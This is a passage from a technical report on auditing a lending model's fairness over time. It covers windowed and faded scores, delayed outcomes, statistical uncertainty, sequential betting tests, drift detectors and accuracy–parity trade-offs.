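A sliding window covers the last W decisions. The lender adds each new decision to the counters and removes the oldest one, so it has to store all W decisions. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing system for clinical risk models, uses windows of 1,200 patients to compare error rates between commercially insured patients and patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes.

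A short window may contain nobody from a small group. If a share p of applicants belongs to the category being counted and they arrive independently, the probability that a window of W decisions contains none of them is (1 − p)<sup>W</sup>. People from B who would repay make up 8% of the lender's applicants, so 19% of 20-decision windows contain none of them, which leaves the equal opportunity gap undefined in those windows. Keeping that share below 1% requires a window of at least 56 decisions. Real arrivals often cluster, which makes empty windows more common. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, checked the formula on 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. For windows of 1,000 transactions, the formula gives a 17.7% chance of no fraud, but 38.1% of the windows had none.

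Software often fills in such missing values without warning. Some libraries set the missing rate to 0, which can produce a large gap between groups. *Fairness Shields* sets the whole score to 0, which looks like parity. A dashboard should leave the value blank.

Exponential fading gives old decisions less weight instead of dropping them at a cut-off. With a fading factor α between 0 and 1, each new decision triggers two steps:

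1. Multiply all four counters by α.
2. Add 1 to the N counter of the applicant's group, and 1 to its P counter if the lender accepted the applicant.

A decision made s steps ago then has weight α<sup>s</sup>, and the weights add up to about 1 ÷ (1 − α). With α = 0.99, the total is equivalent to about 100 decisions, of which only about 20 come from B. The lender can give B's older decisions more weight by fading each group's counters only when someone from that group applies.

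| Score | What happens on a new decision | Memory for the statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | The decision enters the counters | 4 counters |
| Batch | The decision enters the counters, which return to 0 after each batch | 4 counters, plus one saved score per batch |
| Sliding window | The newest decision enters and the oldest leaves | 4 counters and the last W decisions |
| Faded | All counters shrink by α, then the decision enters | 4 decimal numbers |

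Fading needs far less memory than a window, but the difference is rarely decisive for a lender. Prati and de Faria calculate that the confusion matrix of a binary classifier takes 32 bytes with fading, while a window of 100,000 cases takes about 3 megabytes. Updating the window took at most 1.3 times as long as updating with fading.

### A ten-month example

Suppose 100 people from each group apply every month. For five months the lender accepts 60% of A and 40% of B. An update then reverses the rates, so the lender accepts 40% of A and 60% of B for the next five months. The faded score uses counters that are halved at the start of each month.

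| Month | That month alone | Last three months | Faded by half a month | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 7 | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| 8 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 9 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0.00 |

The faded score for month 10 comes from the weights. The last five months have weights 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16, which add up to 1.9375, and the first five add up to 0.0605. The score is

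(0.0605 × 0.2 − 1.9375 × 0.2) ÷ 1.998 = −0.188

In month 6 the cumulative score still shows a 13-point disadvantage for B, although B's acceptance rate is now 20 points higher than A's. A lender that used this score to correct the gap would push the rates further in B's favour. The faded score is almost exactly 0 in the same month, but the lender has not treated the groups equally in any month. A single score near 0 is weak evidence of parity, because an average that moves from a positive gap to a negative one has to pass close to 0.

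### Whether gaps at different times should cancel

The small gaps that worried Iosifidis and colleagues affect more people the longer they last. If B's acceptance rate is 2 percentage points too low and 100 people from B apply each month, applicants from B miss out on 2 loans a month and 120 over five years. The cumulative score stays at 0.02 throughout, so it meets any limit that the monthly scores meet. Cumulative scoring catches a small, steady gap only if the lender sets a tighter limit for the cumulative score than for the monthly ones, which is reasonable because the cumulative score covers more decisions and is less affected by chance.

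The accumulated shortfall is easy to compute. Iosifidis and colleagues use this formula for the number of extra acceptances B would need to match A's rate:

shortfall = N<sub>B</sub> × P<sub>A</sub> ÷ N<sub>A</sub> − P<sub>B</sub>

After five months of the example it is 500 × 300 ÷ 500 − 200 = 100 loans. After ten months it is 0.

The objection is that the early and later imbalances affect different people. Applicants from B whom the lender rejected in the first five months gain nothing when it accepts more people from B later, and the applicants from A who lose out later did not benefit from A's earlier advantage. There can therefore be parity over the whole stream even if every applicant in it was treated unequally.

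Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, make a related point about dividing resources among people who stay in the system. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and accumulates a lot. When Bob joins in round 11, a rule that weighs all past rounds equally may give him most of the resources until he catches up. They suggest that this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him, and propose giving older rounds less weight. They argue this partly on psychological grounds, since people tend to forgive old wrongs more readily than recent ones. That describes how people judge, and someone who is still harmed by an old rejection could reasonably object that it has not faded for them.

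Cumulative scoring is therefore most justified when losses persist. The pay gap that Iosifidis and colleagues cite grew over the careers of the same employees. Rejected borrowers may apply again, and a neighbourhood that got few loans for years may still have fewer businesses. If applicants apply only once and the effects stay with them, a later surplus for their group does much less to repair the harm. In that case, the lender could compensate the people it wrongly rejected, for example by inviting them to reapply, without changing the standard for new applicants.

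In the two-month case from *Fairness Shields*, the lender treated everyone alike within each month, and the 98-point gap arose because the groups applied at different times. Whether that is discrimination depends on why the dates differed. If the lender had advertised to A just before relaxing its standards, the cumulative score would include the effect of that timing, which the monthly scores leave out.

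Iosifidis and colleagues, who advocate cumulative scoring, use the cumulative score to decide when to intervene, but they set the new threshold from a sliding window. They reason that a threshold based on all past cases would adapt too slowly.

### Which scores to report together

No single score in the table shows both what the lender is doing now and what it has done so far. A monthly report could give:

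- the latest complete month, with each group's acceptance rate and number of applicants, split by model version if the model changed
- a faded or windowed score as a trend line, with its fading factor or length
- the cumulative score since a fixed date, with the shortfall in loans

For month 10 these would be −0.20, −0.19 and 0.00, with a shortfall of 0. The difference between the first and last figures shows that the treatment of the groups has changed. The lender should choose both the start date and the measure in advance.

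Any target should also state when the score has to meet it. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes long-term fairness (judged over the whole history), periodic fairness (judged at regular intervals) and anytime fairness (judged after every step). A target such as "a gap below 5 points" could mean any of these. Quarterly or yearly checks match how regulators usually work, but they allow large gaps between checks. *FairMon* (2026), a monitoring tool, plots scores continuously from a stream of decisions and lets users write their own definitions, so one screen can show several time spans.

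### Outcomes that arrive late

Every measure except the statistical parity gap and the acceptance ratio requires outcomes, which may arrive after a short window has closed. If all loans run for a year, none of the loans granted in a three-month window will have completed repayment by the time it closes.

When the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, the known cases are a representative sample of older decisions, so the score is only out of date. In lending the delay usually does depend on the outcome, because a borrower can default in the second month but can finish repaying only at the end. When the lender knows about every default among its 536 loans but only half the repayments, precision appears to be 192 ÷ 256 = 75% in A and 32 ÷ 56 = 57% in B. The gap is 18 points, compared with 13 once all the loans have matured, even though outcomes arrive equally fast in both groups.

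The simplest remedy is to group loans by the month of the decision and compute each month's score only after all of its loans have matured. This removes the distortion, but with one-year loans the newest score measures the model as it was about a year ago.

Prati and de Faria offer an earlier estimate. Their framework fills each missing outcome with a probability and replaces it when the real outcome arrives. They built it to measure a classifier's overall performance; for a discrimination score, the lender would keep a separate confusion matrix for each group. With fading, it works as follows:

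1. When an applicant arrives, convert the model's output into a calibrated probability of repayment, q, using the outcomes known so far. Store q with the case.
2. Multiply every cell of the matrices by α. If the lender accepted the applicant, add q to the group's true positives and 1 − q to its false positives. If it rejected the applicant, add q to the false negatives and 1 − q to the true negatives.
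3. When the outcome y arrives s steps later (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted), add α<sup>s</sup>(y − q) to the cell that received q and subtract the same amount from the cell that received 1 − q.
4. Once α<sup>s</sup> is negligible, stop waiting for the outcome.

Suppose the lender accepts an applicant from B with q = 0.7, so B's true positives rise by 0.7 and its false positives by 0.3. She defaults 50 decisions later. With α = 0.99, her case now has weight 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, so the lender moves 0.605 × 0.7 ≈ 0.42 from true positives to false positives. It has to use the stored q, because a recalculated q would not match the amount originally added.

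The estimate of the cell counts is unbiased if q is calibrated and if, among people with the same score and decision, the chance that an outcome is already known does not depend on the outcome. Early defaults violate the second condition because a default can be known before the loan ends, while full repayment usually cannot. To compare groups, q must also be calibrated within each group, and a conversion fitted mostly to borrowers from group A may not be.

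The danger is greatest for rejected applicants, because their estimates are never replaced. In the example, 16 of the 112 people the lender rejected from B (14%) would have repaid. If the average q for all 112 were 25%, the lender would count 28 false negatives instead of 16, and B's true positive rate would appear to be 70% instead of 80%. If the figure for A were correct, the lender would then measure an equal opportunity gap of 10 points that does not exist.

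Prati and de Faria's own tests had mixed results. On the card transactions, they hid the outcomes of all but a random 10% of the transactions that the model had flagged as fraud. Using only the visible outcomes understated the true positive rate by 43 points on average. The correction reduced this error to 1 point, but the error was 14 points when outcomes also arrived late. On a set of network connections, some of them attacks, the corrected true positive rate was almost exact, but precision was 9 points too low. In a simulation where every outcome eventually arrived but took longer for positive cases, the uncorrected rate was nearly right, and the correction made it about 5 points too high.

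The estimate depended heavily on calibration. One run on the card data used the model's raw outputs instead of calibrated probabilities. The estimated F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 0.95, while the true value was 0.01. The estimate was too high because it relied on the model's confidence in its fraud warnings, which was very high even though nearly all of them were wrong.

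The method works best when delays are short compared with the memory of the score. If delays are longer than the window, every case leaves the window before its outcome arrives. The score then consists entirely of the model's own estimates of how its decisions will turn out, so it cannot show that the model underrates good risks in B. For one-year loans, the lender should use the matured months as its measurement and treat the filled-in score as provisional. Prati and de Faria recommend publishing the share of each figure that rests on verified outcomes. The lender should give that share for each group separately, since a precision gap means little if 90% of the loans to A have matured but only 60% of the loans to B.

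## Telling a real change in the score from noise and finding its cause

Even a score built from a complete and correct log changes from month to month by chance, because different people apply each time. Cano and colleagues compare a stream of decisions to a series of coin tosses in which each coin may have its own bias. An observer might want to know the average of the tosses so far, the average bias of the coins so far, or the bias of the coin now in use. The lender knows the average of the tosses exactly, because it knows that it accepted 56% of A and 44% of B. It can only estimate the biases, which describe how the model treats such applicants in general.

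### The standard error of a gap

Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. If everyone in a group has a probability p of acceptance, one decision has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent decisions has variance p(1 − p) ÷ n. The variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lies from the truth, is the square root of that sum:

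standard error = √[ p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>) ÷ n<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>) ÷ n<sub>B</sub> ]

The lender's standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 800 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 200) = 0.039. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the lender's runs from about 0.04 to 0.20. The lender can rule out a gap of zero, but the true gap could easily be 5 percentage points or 19.

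Group B accounts for four-fifths of the variance because it is the smaller group. Doubling the number of applicants from A would lower the standard error only to 0.037, while doubling the number from B would lower it to 0.030.

In a window of 100 applicants, 80 from A and 20 from B, the standard error is 0.124 and the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.36. This interval includes both zero and a gap of 30 points, so the result is not evidence of parity. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, the lender needs about 840 applicants. For a gap of 5 points, it needs about 4,800.

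Measures that depend on outcomes count fewer people, so most of them are less certain still:

| Measure | People counted in A and B | Gap | Standard error, 1,000 applicants | Standard error, 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity gap | 800 and 200 | 0.12 | 0.039 | 0.124 |
| Predictive equality gap | 320 and 120 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.135 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 480 and 80 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.153 |
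| Predictive parity gap | 448 and 88 | 0.13 | 0.050 | 0.159 |

In the window of 100, the equal opportunity gap depends on eight people from B, and its interval extends 30 points in each direction.

A change between two periods is harder to establish than a gap within one, because both periods contribute error. Suppose the lender accepts 38% of group B among its next 1,000 applicants, so that the gap rises from 12 points to 18. Each gap has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the change between them has a standard error of √(3.9² + 3.9²) = 5.5 points. Even if the underlying gap had stayed the same, a change of at least 6 points would appear more than a quarter of the time. The lender would need about 6,600 applicants in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. This calculation assumes that the two periods have separate applicants, so it does not apply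 to successive sliding windows, which share most of their decisions.

### When a group is too small to judge

The formula relies on a large-sample approximation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the approximation holds for the statistical parity gap as samples grow, and recommends a different method if any of four counts (accepted and rejected, in each group) is below 30. In the window of 100, the lender accepts about nine people from B and rejects eleven, so it should use the other method.

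The formula can fail badly in small groups. If five people from B apply and the lender rejects them all, p(1 − p) is 0, and the formula implies no uncertainty about B's acceptance rate. A Bayesian alternative starts by treating every possible set of rates as equally plausible, then updates this with the observed counts. It draws many sets of rates from the result and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. After five rejections, the 95% range for B's acceptance rate would be 0.4% to 46%.

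Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for the disadvantage to be significant at the 5% level. If the model rejects 90% of people, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members. This limits audits of people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women from one ethnic minority, because each added characteristic makes the group smaller.

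Ferrara and colleagues would use a significance test instead of a fixed limit on the gap, because a fixed limit treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. But with a million applicants in the lender's proportions, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point would be significantly different from zero, though few people would care about it. A lender can combine the test and the limit by choosing a tolerance beforehand and comparing the interval with it. If the whole interval lies above the tolerance, the model violates it, and if the whole interval lies below, the model complies. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender can't tell which is true, because its interval runs from 4 to 20 points.

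### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A single 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If a lender with no gap between groups tests each month's decisions separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. If each test instead covers all decisions so far, the tests share data and false alarms build up more slowly, but ten evenly spaced tests still raise the chance to about 19%. Cano and colleagues note that on an endless stream, a monitor with a fixed chance of error at each moment will almost surely be wrong at some point.

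*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees. A monitor is pointwise sound if, at any given moment, its interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. It is uniformly sound if there is a 95% probability that its intervals contain the true value at every moment, including future ones. Statisticians call such a series of intervals a confidence sequence. These intervals are wider than pointwise ones, but the guarantee still holds if the lender checks them after every decision and acts whenever it likes.

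If the lender knows in advance how many times it will check the score, it can use a simpler correction. For 12 checks, it can divide the 5% error rate equally among them, which means using 2.87 standard errors instead of 1.96. This makes each interval about 46% wider.

Henzinger and colleagues model lending as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. An applicant arrives with a group and a credit score, the bank approves or rejects the loan, and the next applicant arrives. Their monitor observes these events without access to the bank's model, and it updated its interval in less than a millisecond. If some of the states are hidden, such as the credit scores, the monitor requires stronger assumptions, namely that the process has settled into a stable pattern and that there is a known limit on how long the past affects it.

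Both versions assume that the underlying probabilities are fixed, which is doubtful for a classifier that keeps learning. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) relaxes this assumption. After each lending event, its monitor gives an interval for a disparity that changes over time, such as the difference between two groups' average credit scores. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the guarantee on this interval is only pointwise, meaning that it applies to each time separately and not to all times together.

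### Auditing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid at every look and also allows the model to change. An imaginary bettor suspects that the model treats the groups differently. She starts with a wealth of 1 and plays repeated rounds:

1. She chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½ before she sees the next decisions. A positive stake is a bet that A does better.
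2. She observes one new decision from each group. The result g is 1 if the lender accepts only the person from A, −1 if it accepts only the person from B, and 0 if it treats both alike.
3. She multiplies her wealth by 1 + λg.
4. She raises the alarm if her wealth reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 5%, she needs a wealth of 20.

If both groups have the same acceptance rate, g averages 0, so she can't expect to gain whatever stakes she chooses. In a fair game like this, if her money starts at 1 and never goes below 0, the probability that it ever reaches 1 ÷ α is at most α (Ville's inequality). This bound covers the whole game, so she can check her money after every round without raising that probability.

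With a stake of 0.25, her wealth rises by a quarter when g is 1 and falls by a quarter when g is −1. At the lender's rates, g is 1 in about 31% of pairs and −1 in about 19%. The best constant stake, about 0.24, makes her wealth grow by roughly 1.4% per pair, so it would typically reach 20 after about 210 pairs. But she does not know the best stake, so the method starts with a stake of 0 and adjusts it after each result, which takes longer.

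Four times as many people apply from A as from B, so the bettor waits until she has a new decision from each group. If several have built up in one group, she uses their average.

The expected wait is at most of the order of

(1 ÷ Δ²) × log(1 ÷ (Δ²α))

where Δ is the size of the gap. Under this formula, halving the gap more than quadruples the wait. To test against a tolerance ε instead of zero, the bettor splits her money between two games. One uses g − ε as the result, and the other uses −g − ε to look for a gap in the opposite direction. Each has to reach 2 ÷ α. The gap in the formula becomes Δ − ε, so with a 12-point gap and a 5-point tolerance, the wait more than triples.

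Betting can also produce a confidence sequence. The bettor plays a separate game for each possible gap m, with g − m as the result. The values of m for which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 20 form a range. If the true gap is constant, then with probability at least 95% this range contains it at all times.

The test remains valid when the lender updates the model between rounds, because the bettor sets each stake before she sees the decisions. It then tests the hypothesis that the gap is zero at every moment. The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays above some minimum size, but it may miss one that opens and then closes. An alarm is evidence that a gap existed at some point, but it doesn't show that the gap is still there or identify the model version responsible.

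Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. Their data included credit defaults, where true positive rates differed by about 3 points between groups, and health insurance, where they differed by about 6. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without correction produced far more false alarms than intended. Correcting it by halving the permitted false-alarm rate with each batch made it slow to detect real gaps. Betting kept false alarms within the limit and was almost always the fastest method at a given false-alarm rate. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its limit, because shuffling is valid only if early and late cases are interchangeable.

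### Tests that can also confirm compliance

When a bettor's wealth stays low, the classifier may be at parity or there may be too little data to detect a gap. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that can conclude either that the gap exceeds a tolerance or that it falls within it. After each decision by the classifier, the test compares the best-fitting explanation with a gap above the tolerance to the best-fitting one with a gap within it. The audit stops when one explanation fits sufficiently better than the other, or when it runs out of cases.

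They tested models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, auditing each model 20 times with a tolerance of 5 points and a limit of 4,000 cases per audit. On the Adult data, where the gap between men and women in positive predictions was about 17 points, the audits detected the violation after about 200 cases on average. On census data from California, where the gap was about 9 points, the audits took about 2,400 cases, and over a quarter of the audits were inconclusive.

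Equal opportunity was harder to audit. On Adult, the two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, and 80% and 70% of their audits, respectively, were inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller pool, since the measure counts only people who truly earn above $50,000. These gaps were also much closer to the tolerance than the 17-point gap, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the measure itself.

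In the same experiment, a test that always used all 3,362 available cases was necessarily right every time, because the researchers had computed the correct answer from those same cases. A more serious limitation is that the researchers' stopping thresholds come from a simpler kind of test and carry no exact guarantee about error rates. One compliant model failed 10% of its audits. A lender that needs a provable limit on false alarms would be better served by betting or a confidence sequence.

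### A monitor that smooths early results

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, use a simpler safeguard against early noise. Their monitor is written in RTLola, a language for checking streams of events as they arrive. It links all events about the same person, so that a screening and a later arrest count as one case. It then estimates each rate as

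estimated rate = (favourable cases + γκ) ÷ (all cases + κ)

where γ is a prior guess at the rate and κ is the number of imaginary cases that the guess is worth. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimated rates differ by more than a limit.

In a simulated hiring process that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, a monitor with γ = 0.5, κ = 24 and a limit of 10 points raised alarms continuously from about time point 85. It raised none for a process that accepted 50% of both. The team also tested the monitor on COMPAS, the reoffending tool, with κ = 100. The team waited two years after each screening because it could not confirm sooner that a person had not reoffended within the period COMPAS predicts. Once the first cases had reached two years, the monitor detected the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants in less than a month.

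The smoothing delays alarms without controlling how often they are wrong. It can also hide a real gap, because the imaginary cases have more influence on the smaller group. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 100, the lender's estimated rates would be 55.3% for A and 46% for B. The 12-point gap would appear as 9.3 points, below the 10-point limit for an alarm. With κ = 24, it would appear as 11.2 points and trigger one. Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing κ and the limit by simulation. In 2,000 simulated university admission rounds, low settings produced many alarms. A lender could run similar simulations with its own group sizes to see how often a fair model would cause an alarm and how long an unfair one would go undetected.

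### A score can change while the model stays the same

After establishing that the score has changed, the lender has to find out why. As shown earlier, a group's acceptance rate is its false positive rate plus its base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates.

If B's base rate falls from 40% to 30% and the model stays the same, B's acceptance rate falls from 44% to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 38%. The statistical parity gap rises from 12 points to 18, and the equal opportunity gap stays at 0.

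The update described at the start of the report also raised the statistical parity gap to 18 points, by making the model worse at recognising good risks in B. The other measures tell the two cases apart:

| Measure | Original | B's base rate falls to 30% | The model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity gap | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
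| Predictive equality gap | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The column for the fall in B's base rate matches what Asiaee and Aryan prove. If the model and the characteristics of good and bad risks in each group stay the same, a shift in base rates doesn't change the equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps, but it can change the statistical parity and predictive parity gaps.

When base rates drift, the statistical parity gap stays the same only if the change in base rate, multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, is equal for both groups. In the lender's case that difference is 0.6 in both groups, so both base rates would have to rise or fall by the same number of points. If A's base rate also fell by 10 points, to 50%, the gap would return to 12 points. The gap also stays the same if the model accepts good and bad risks equally often, but such a model is useless.

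In their simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed near 3 points, while the statistical parity gap rose from almost 0 to more than 20. They also resampled real datasets, including Adult, to create shifts in base rates. They designed the resampling to satisfy the assumption, so these experiments confirm the algebra but don't show how often real shifts take this form.

The same formula gives an estimate of a new base rate before any loans mature. If B's true and false positive rates are still 80% and 20%, an acceptance rate of 38% implies a base rate of (0.38 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 30%. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to predict how a model will perform on new, unlabelled cases. But the estimate assumes that the true and false positive rates have not changed, so it cannot be used to test whether they have. If the model had started to reject more good risks from B, the calculation would wrongly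 show a fall in B's base rate.

### Separating the model from the applicants

A lender that keeps copies of earlier models can separate the causes directly:

1. Rule out errors in the log, such as a new version of the group proxy or a batch of missing outcomes.
2. Run the old and new models on the same cases, preferably ones that neither has learned from. Any difference in the gap comes from the model or its threshold.
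3. Run one model on cases from before and after the change. Any difference beyond chance comes from the applicants.
4. When outcomes arrive, compare base rates, true positive rates and false positive rates for each group. If only the base rates have moved, the explanation in the table's middle column fits. If one unchanged model now has different error rates, the link between features and repayment has probably changed too, or the mix of good or bad risks has.

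Suppose B's base rate has fallen to 30% and the lender has also installed the update. The four combinations give these statistical parity gaps:

| | Old applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| New model | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The gap has risen by 10 points. Changing the model first adds 6 points, and then changing the applicants adds 4. In the opposite order, the applicants add 6 and the model adds 4. The order matters because the new model accepts fewer good risks from B, so having fewer good risks in the group makes less difference under that model. The lender can report the results for both orders or their average, which is 5 points for each cause.

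Using the same cases also removes much of the noise. Suppose the update changes the decisions on the original 1,000 applicants only by rejecting 16 people from each group whom the lender used to accept. The gap changes by 6 points, which is clearly more than chance. The standard error is only about 2 points because only the people whose decisions changed contribute to the uncertainty. With two separate sets of 1,000 applicants, the standard error would be 5.5 points and the same change would be inconclusive. The advantage would be smaller if the new model also reversed many decisions in the other direction.

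A lender can carry out step 2 for the statistical parity gap before installing an update, because measuring this gap doesn't require outcomes.

### Audits that allow for later updates

An outside audit may take months, and the owner may want to change the model in the meantime. Under Yan and Zhang's (2022) approach, the owner could update the model only if the new version made the same predictions on a chosen set of audit cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this set is large enough to fix almost the entire model, so the owner can hardly change anything.

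In their approach, the owner tells the auditor which class of models it might switch to, such as random forests of a certain size. The auditor sees only a sample of the current model's decisions. It uses this sample to estimate the statistical parity gap, then looks for models in the new class with the same gap. The auditor finds one such model in a weak audit and tries to identify all of them in a strong audit.

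The number of cases a weak audit needs depends on how flexible the new class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Straight-line classifiers with two features have a VC dimension of 3, since they can sort three suitably placed points in all eight ways. An auditor of statistical parity only needs to know how many people from each group a model accepts, which makes many of the eight ways equivalent. Ajarra and Basu count five distinct patterns when two of the points belong to one group and one to the other. They use such counts to define a smaller measure, the SP dimension, and prove that the number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to it. The number also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error requires about four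 times as many cases.

The upper limit on the number needed is higher when the groups are unequal in size, because it contains the factor 1 ÷ (α(1 − α)), where α here is one group's share of the sample. This factor is 6.25 for the lender's 20% and 4 for groups of equal size. The variance formula for the gap contains the same factor.

In experiments, they replaced a logistic regression with either a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student performance data. They drew a limited number of candidate models from each class, because checking every model in an infinite class is generally infeasible.

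An approved update keeps the old gap, so if the original model had a gap of 12 points, its replacement does too. The replacement could still reject more good risks from B and offset them by accepting more bad risks from B. The approval also doesn't cover a change in base rates, which can move the gap after the audit.

### When an adaptive model hides the change

Many monitoring systems watch a model's errors for signs of concept drift. A common kind of detector, the cumulative detector, adds up excess errors. After each case it updates a total S:

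S ← max(0, S + e − p<sub>0</sub> − δ)

Here e is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p<sub>0</sub> is the normal error rate, and δ is a small allowance. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. If the error rate jumps by 33 points and δ is 0.01, S grows by about 0.32 per case and takes about 156 cases to reach a threshold of 50.

Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Blind Spot Paradox* that an adaptive classifier can correct its errors before the detector's total reaches the threshold. They studied adaptive random forests, which combine many decision trees, update them after each case, and replace outdated ones. With a jump of 33 points and a threshold of 50, the detector caught none of 100 changes.

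With a threshold of 25, the detector caught 92% of changes near that size but only 4% of those with a jump of 50 points. Larger changes were harder to detect because the forest adapted to them faster. Ordinary learning within the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error. Replacing trees removed only about 1%, but this mattered near the threshold. When the researchers blocked all replacements, the detector with a threshold of 50 caught 49 of 100 changes instead of none.

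Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. On a noisy stream, the forest sometimes replaces trees unnecessarily, and the untrained replacements cause bursts of errors. In a benchmark of insect data with one real change, the detector raised 86 alarms when it monitored an adaptive forest and 7 when it monitored a single non-adaptive tree.

Detectors that compare the average error in the older and newer parts of a recent window mostly avoided the blind spot. On simulated financial data, one of these, ADWIN, found 1,063 of 1,080 changes in an adaptive forest, while a cumulative detector found none. When the researchers switched off the forest's drift response, the cumulative detector found 913, but the forest was then up to 24 points less accurate than the adaptive one after severe changes.

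A lender could avoid that loss by letting the adaptive model make the decisions and running a frozen copy only for monitoring. The copy's errors would persist after a change, and the lender could also use it to compare the old and new models.

It is unclear how often the blind spot occurs in lending. Minato and colleagues found it mainly in abrupt, simulated changes. Error barely jumped in their three bank-fraud datasets, so it could not appear there. They also assumed that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, but a lender waits months for outcomes, and this delay slows both the model and the detector.

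A detector that monitors only overall errors can also miss a change in discrimination. If the error rate in B rises by 30 points and the rate in A stays the same, the overall rate rises by only 6 points, because B makes up a fifth of applicants. In the simulations, no threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate could catch a jump of less than about 12 points. A separate detector for B would measure the full 30-point rise, although it would receive only one case in five.

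## Estimating what a lower score costs in accuracy

A lender that has confirmed a gap and traced it to its model may want to reduce the gap, and will want to know how much accuracy it would lose by doing so. This loss is easiest to work out when the population is fixed and the model is no longer being updated.

### The most accurate rule

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's probability p of repaying. Accepting the applicant is the right decision with probability p, and rejecting is right with probability 1 − p, so accepting is more likely to be right whenever p is above one half. Applying this rule, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, to everyone gives the highest accuracy possible with the lender's information.

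The earlier tables count decisions and don't include these probabilities, so we assume they are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the base rates used throughout, and A still supplies 800 of the 1,000 applicants.

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts 500 people from A (62.5%) and 75 from B (37.5%), a statistical parity gap of 25 points. In A, accepted applicants repay 75% of the time, and rejected applicants would default 65% of the time. Accuracy in A is therefore 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.65 = 71.25%. B is a mirror image of A, so its accuracy is the same.

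### The cheapest way to close the gap

To narrow the gap, the lender has to reject some people from A with p above 0.5, or accept some from B with p below 0.5. Rejecting someone with p = 0.54 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. In general, the loss is 2p − 1 for each such rejection and 1 − 2p for each such acceptance.

Narrowing the gap by one point takes 8 more rejections in A or 2 more acceptances in B. The lender should use whichever is cheaper at the moment, starting with people close to one half, until the next point costs the same in both groups. If T<sub>A</sub> and T<sub>B</sub> are the two thresholds, that happens when

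0.8 × (2T<sub>A</sub> − 1) = 0.2 × (1 − 2T<sub>B</sub>)

If the two sides differed, the lender could gain accuracy at the same gap by moving the threshold on the more expensive side back towards one half and the other one further away. Calling the common value t and solving for the thresholds gives

T<sub>A</sub> = 1/2 + t ÷ (2 × share of A)

T<sub>B</sub> = 1/2 − t ÷ (2 × share of B)

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that thresholds of this form give the highest accuracy for any limit on the gap. B's threshold moves four times as far as A's because B is a quarter of A's size.

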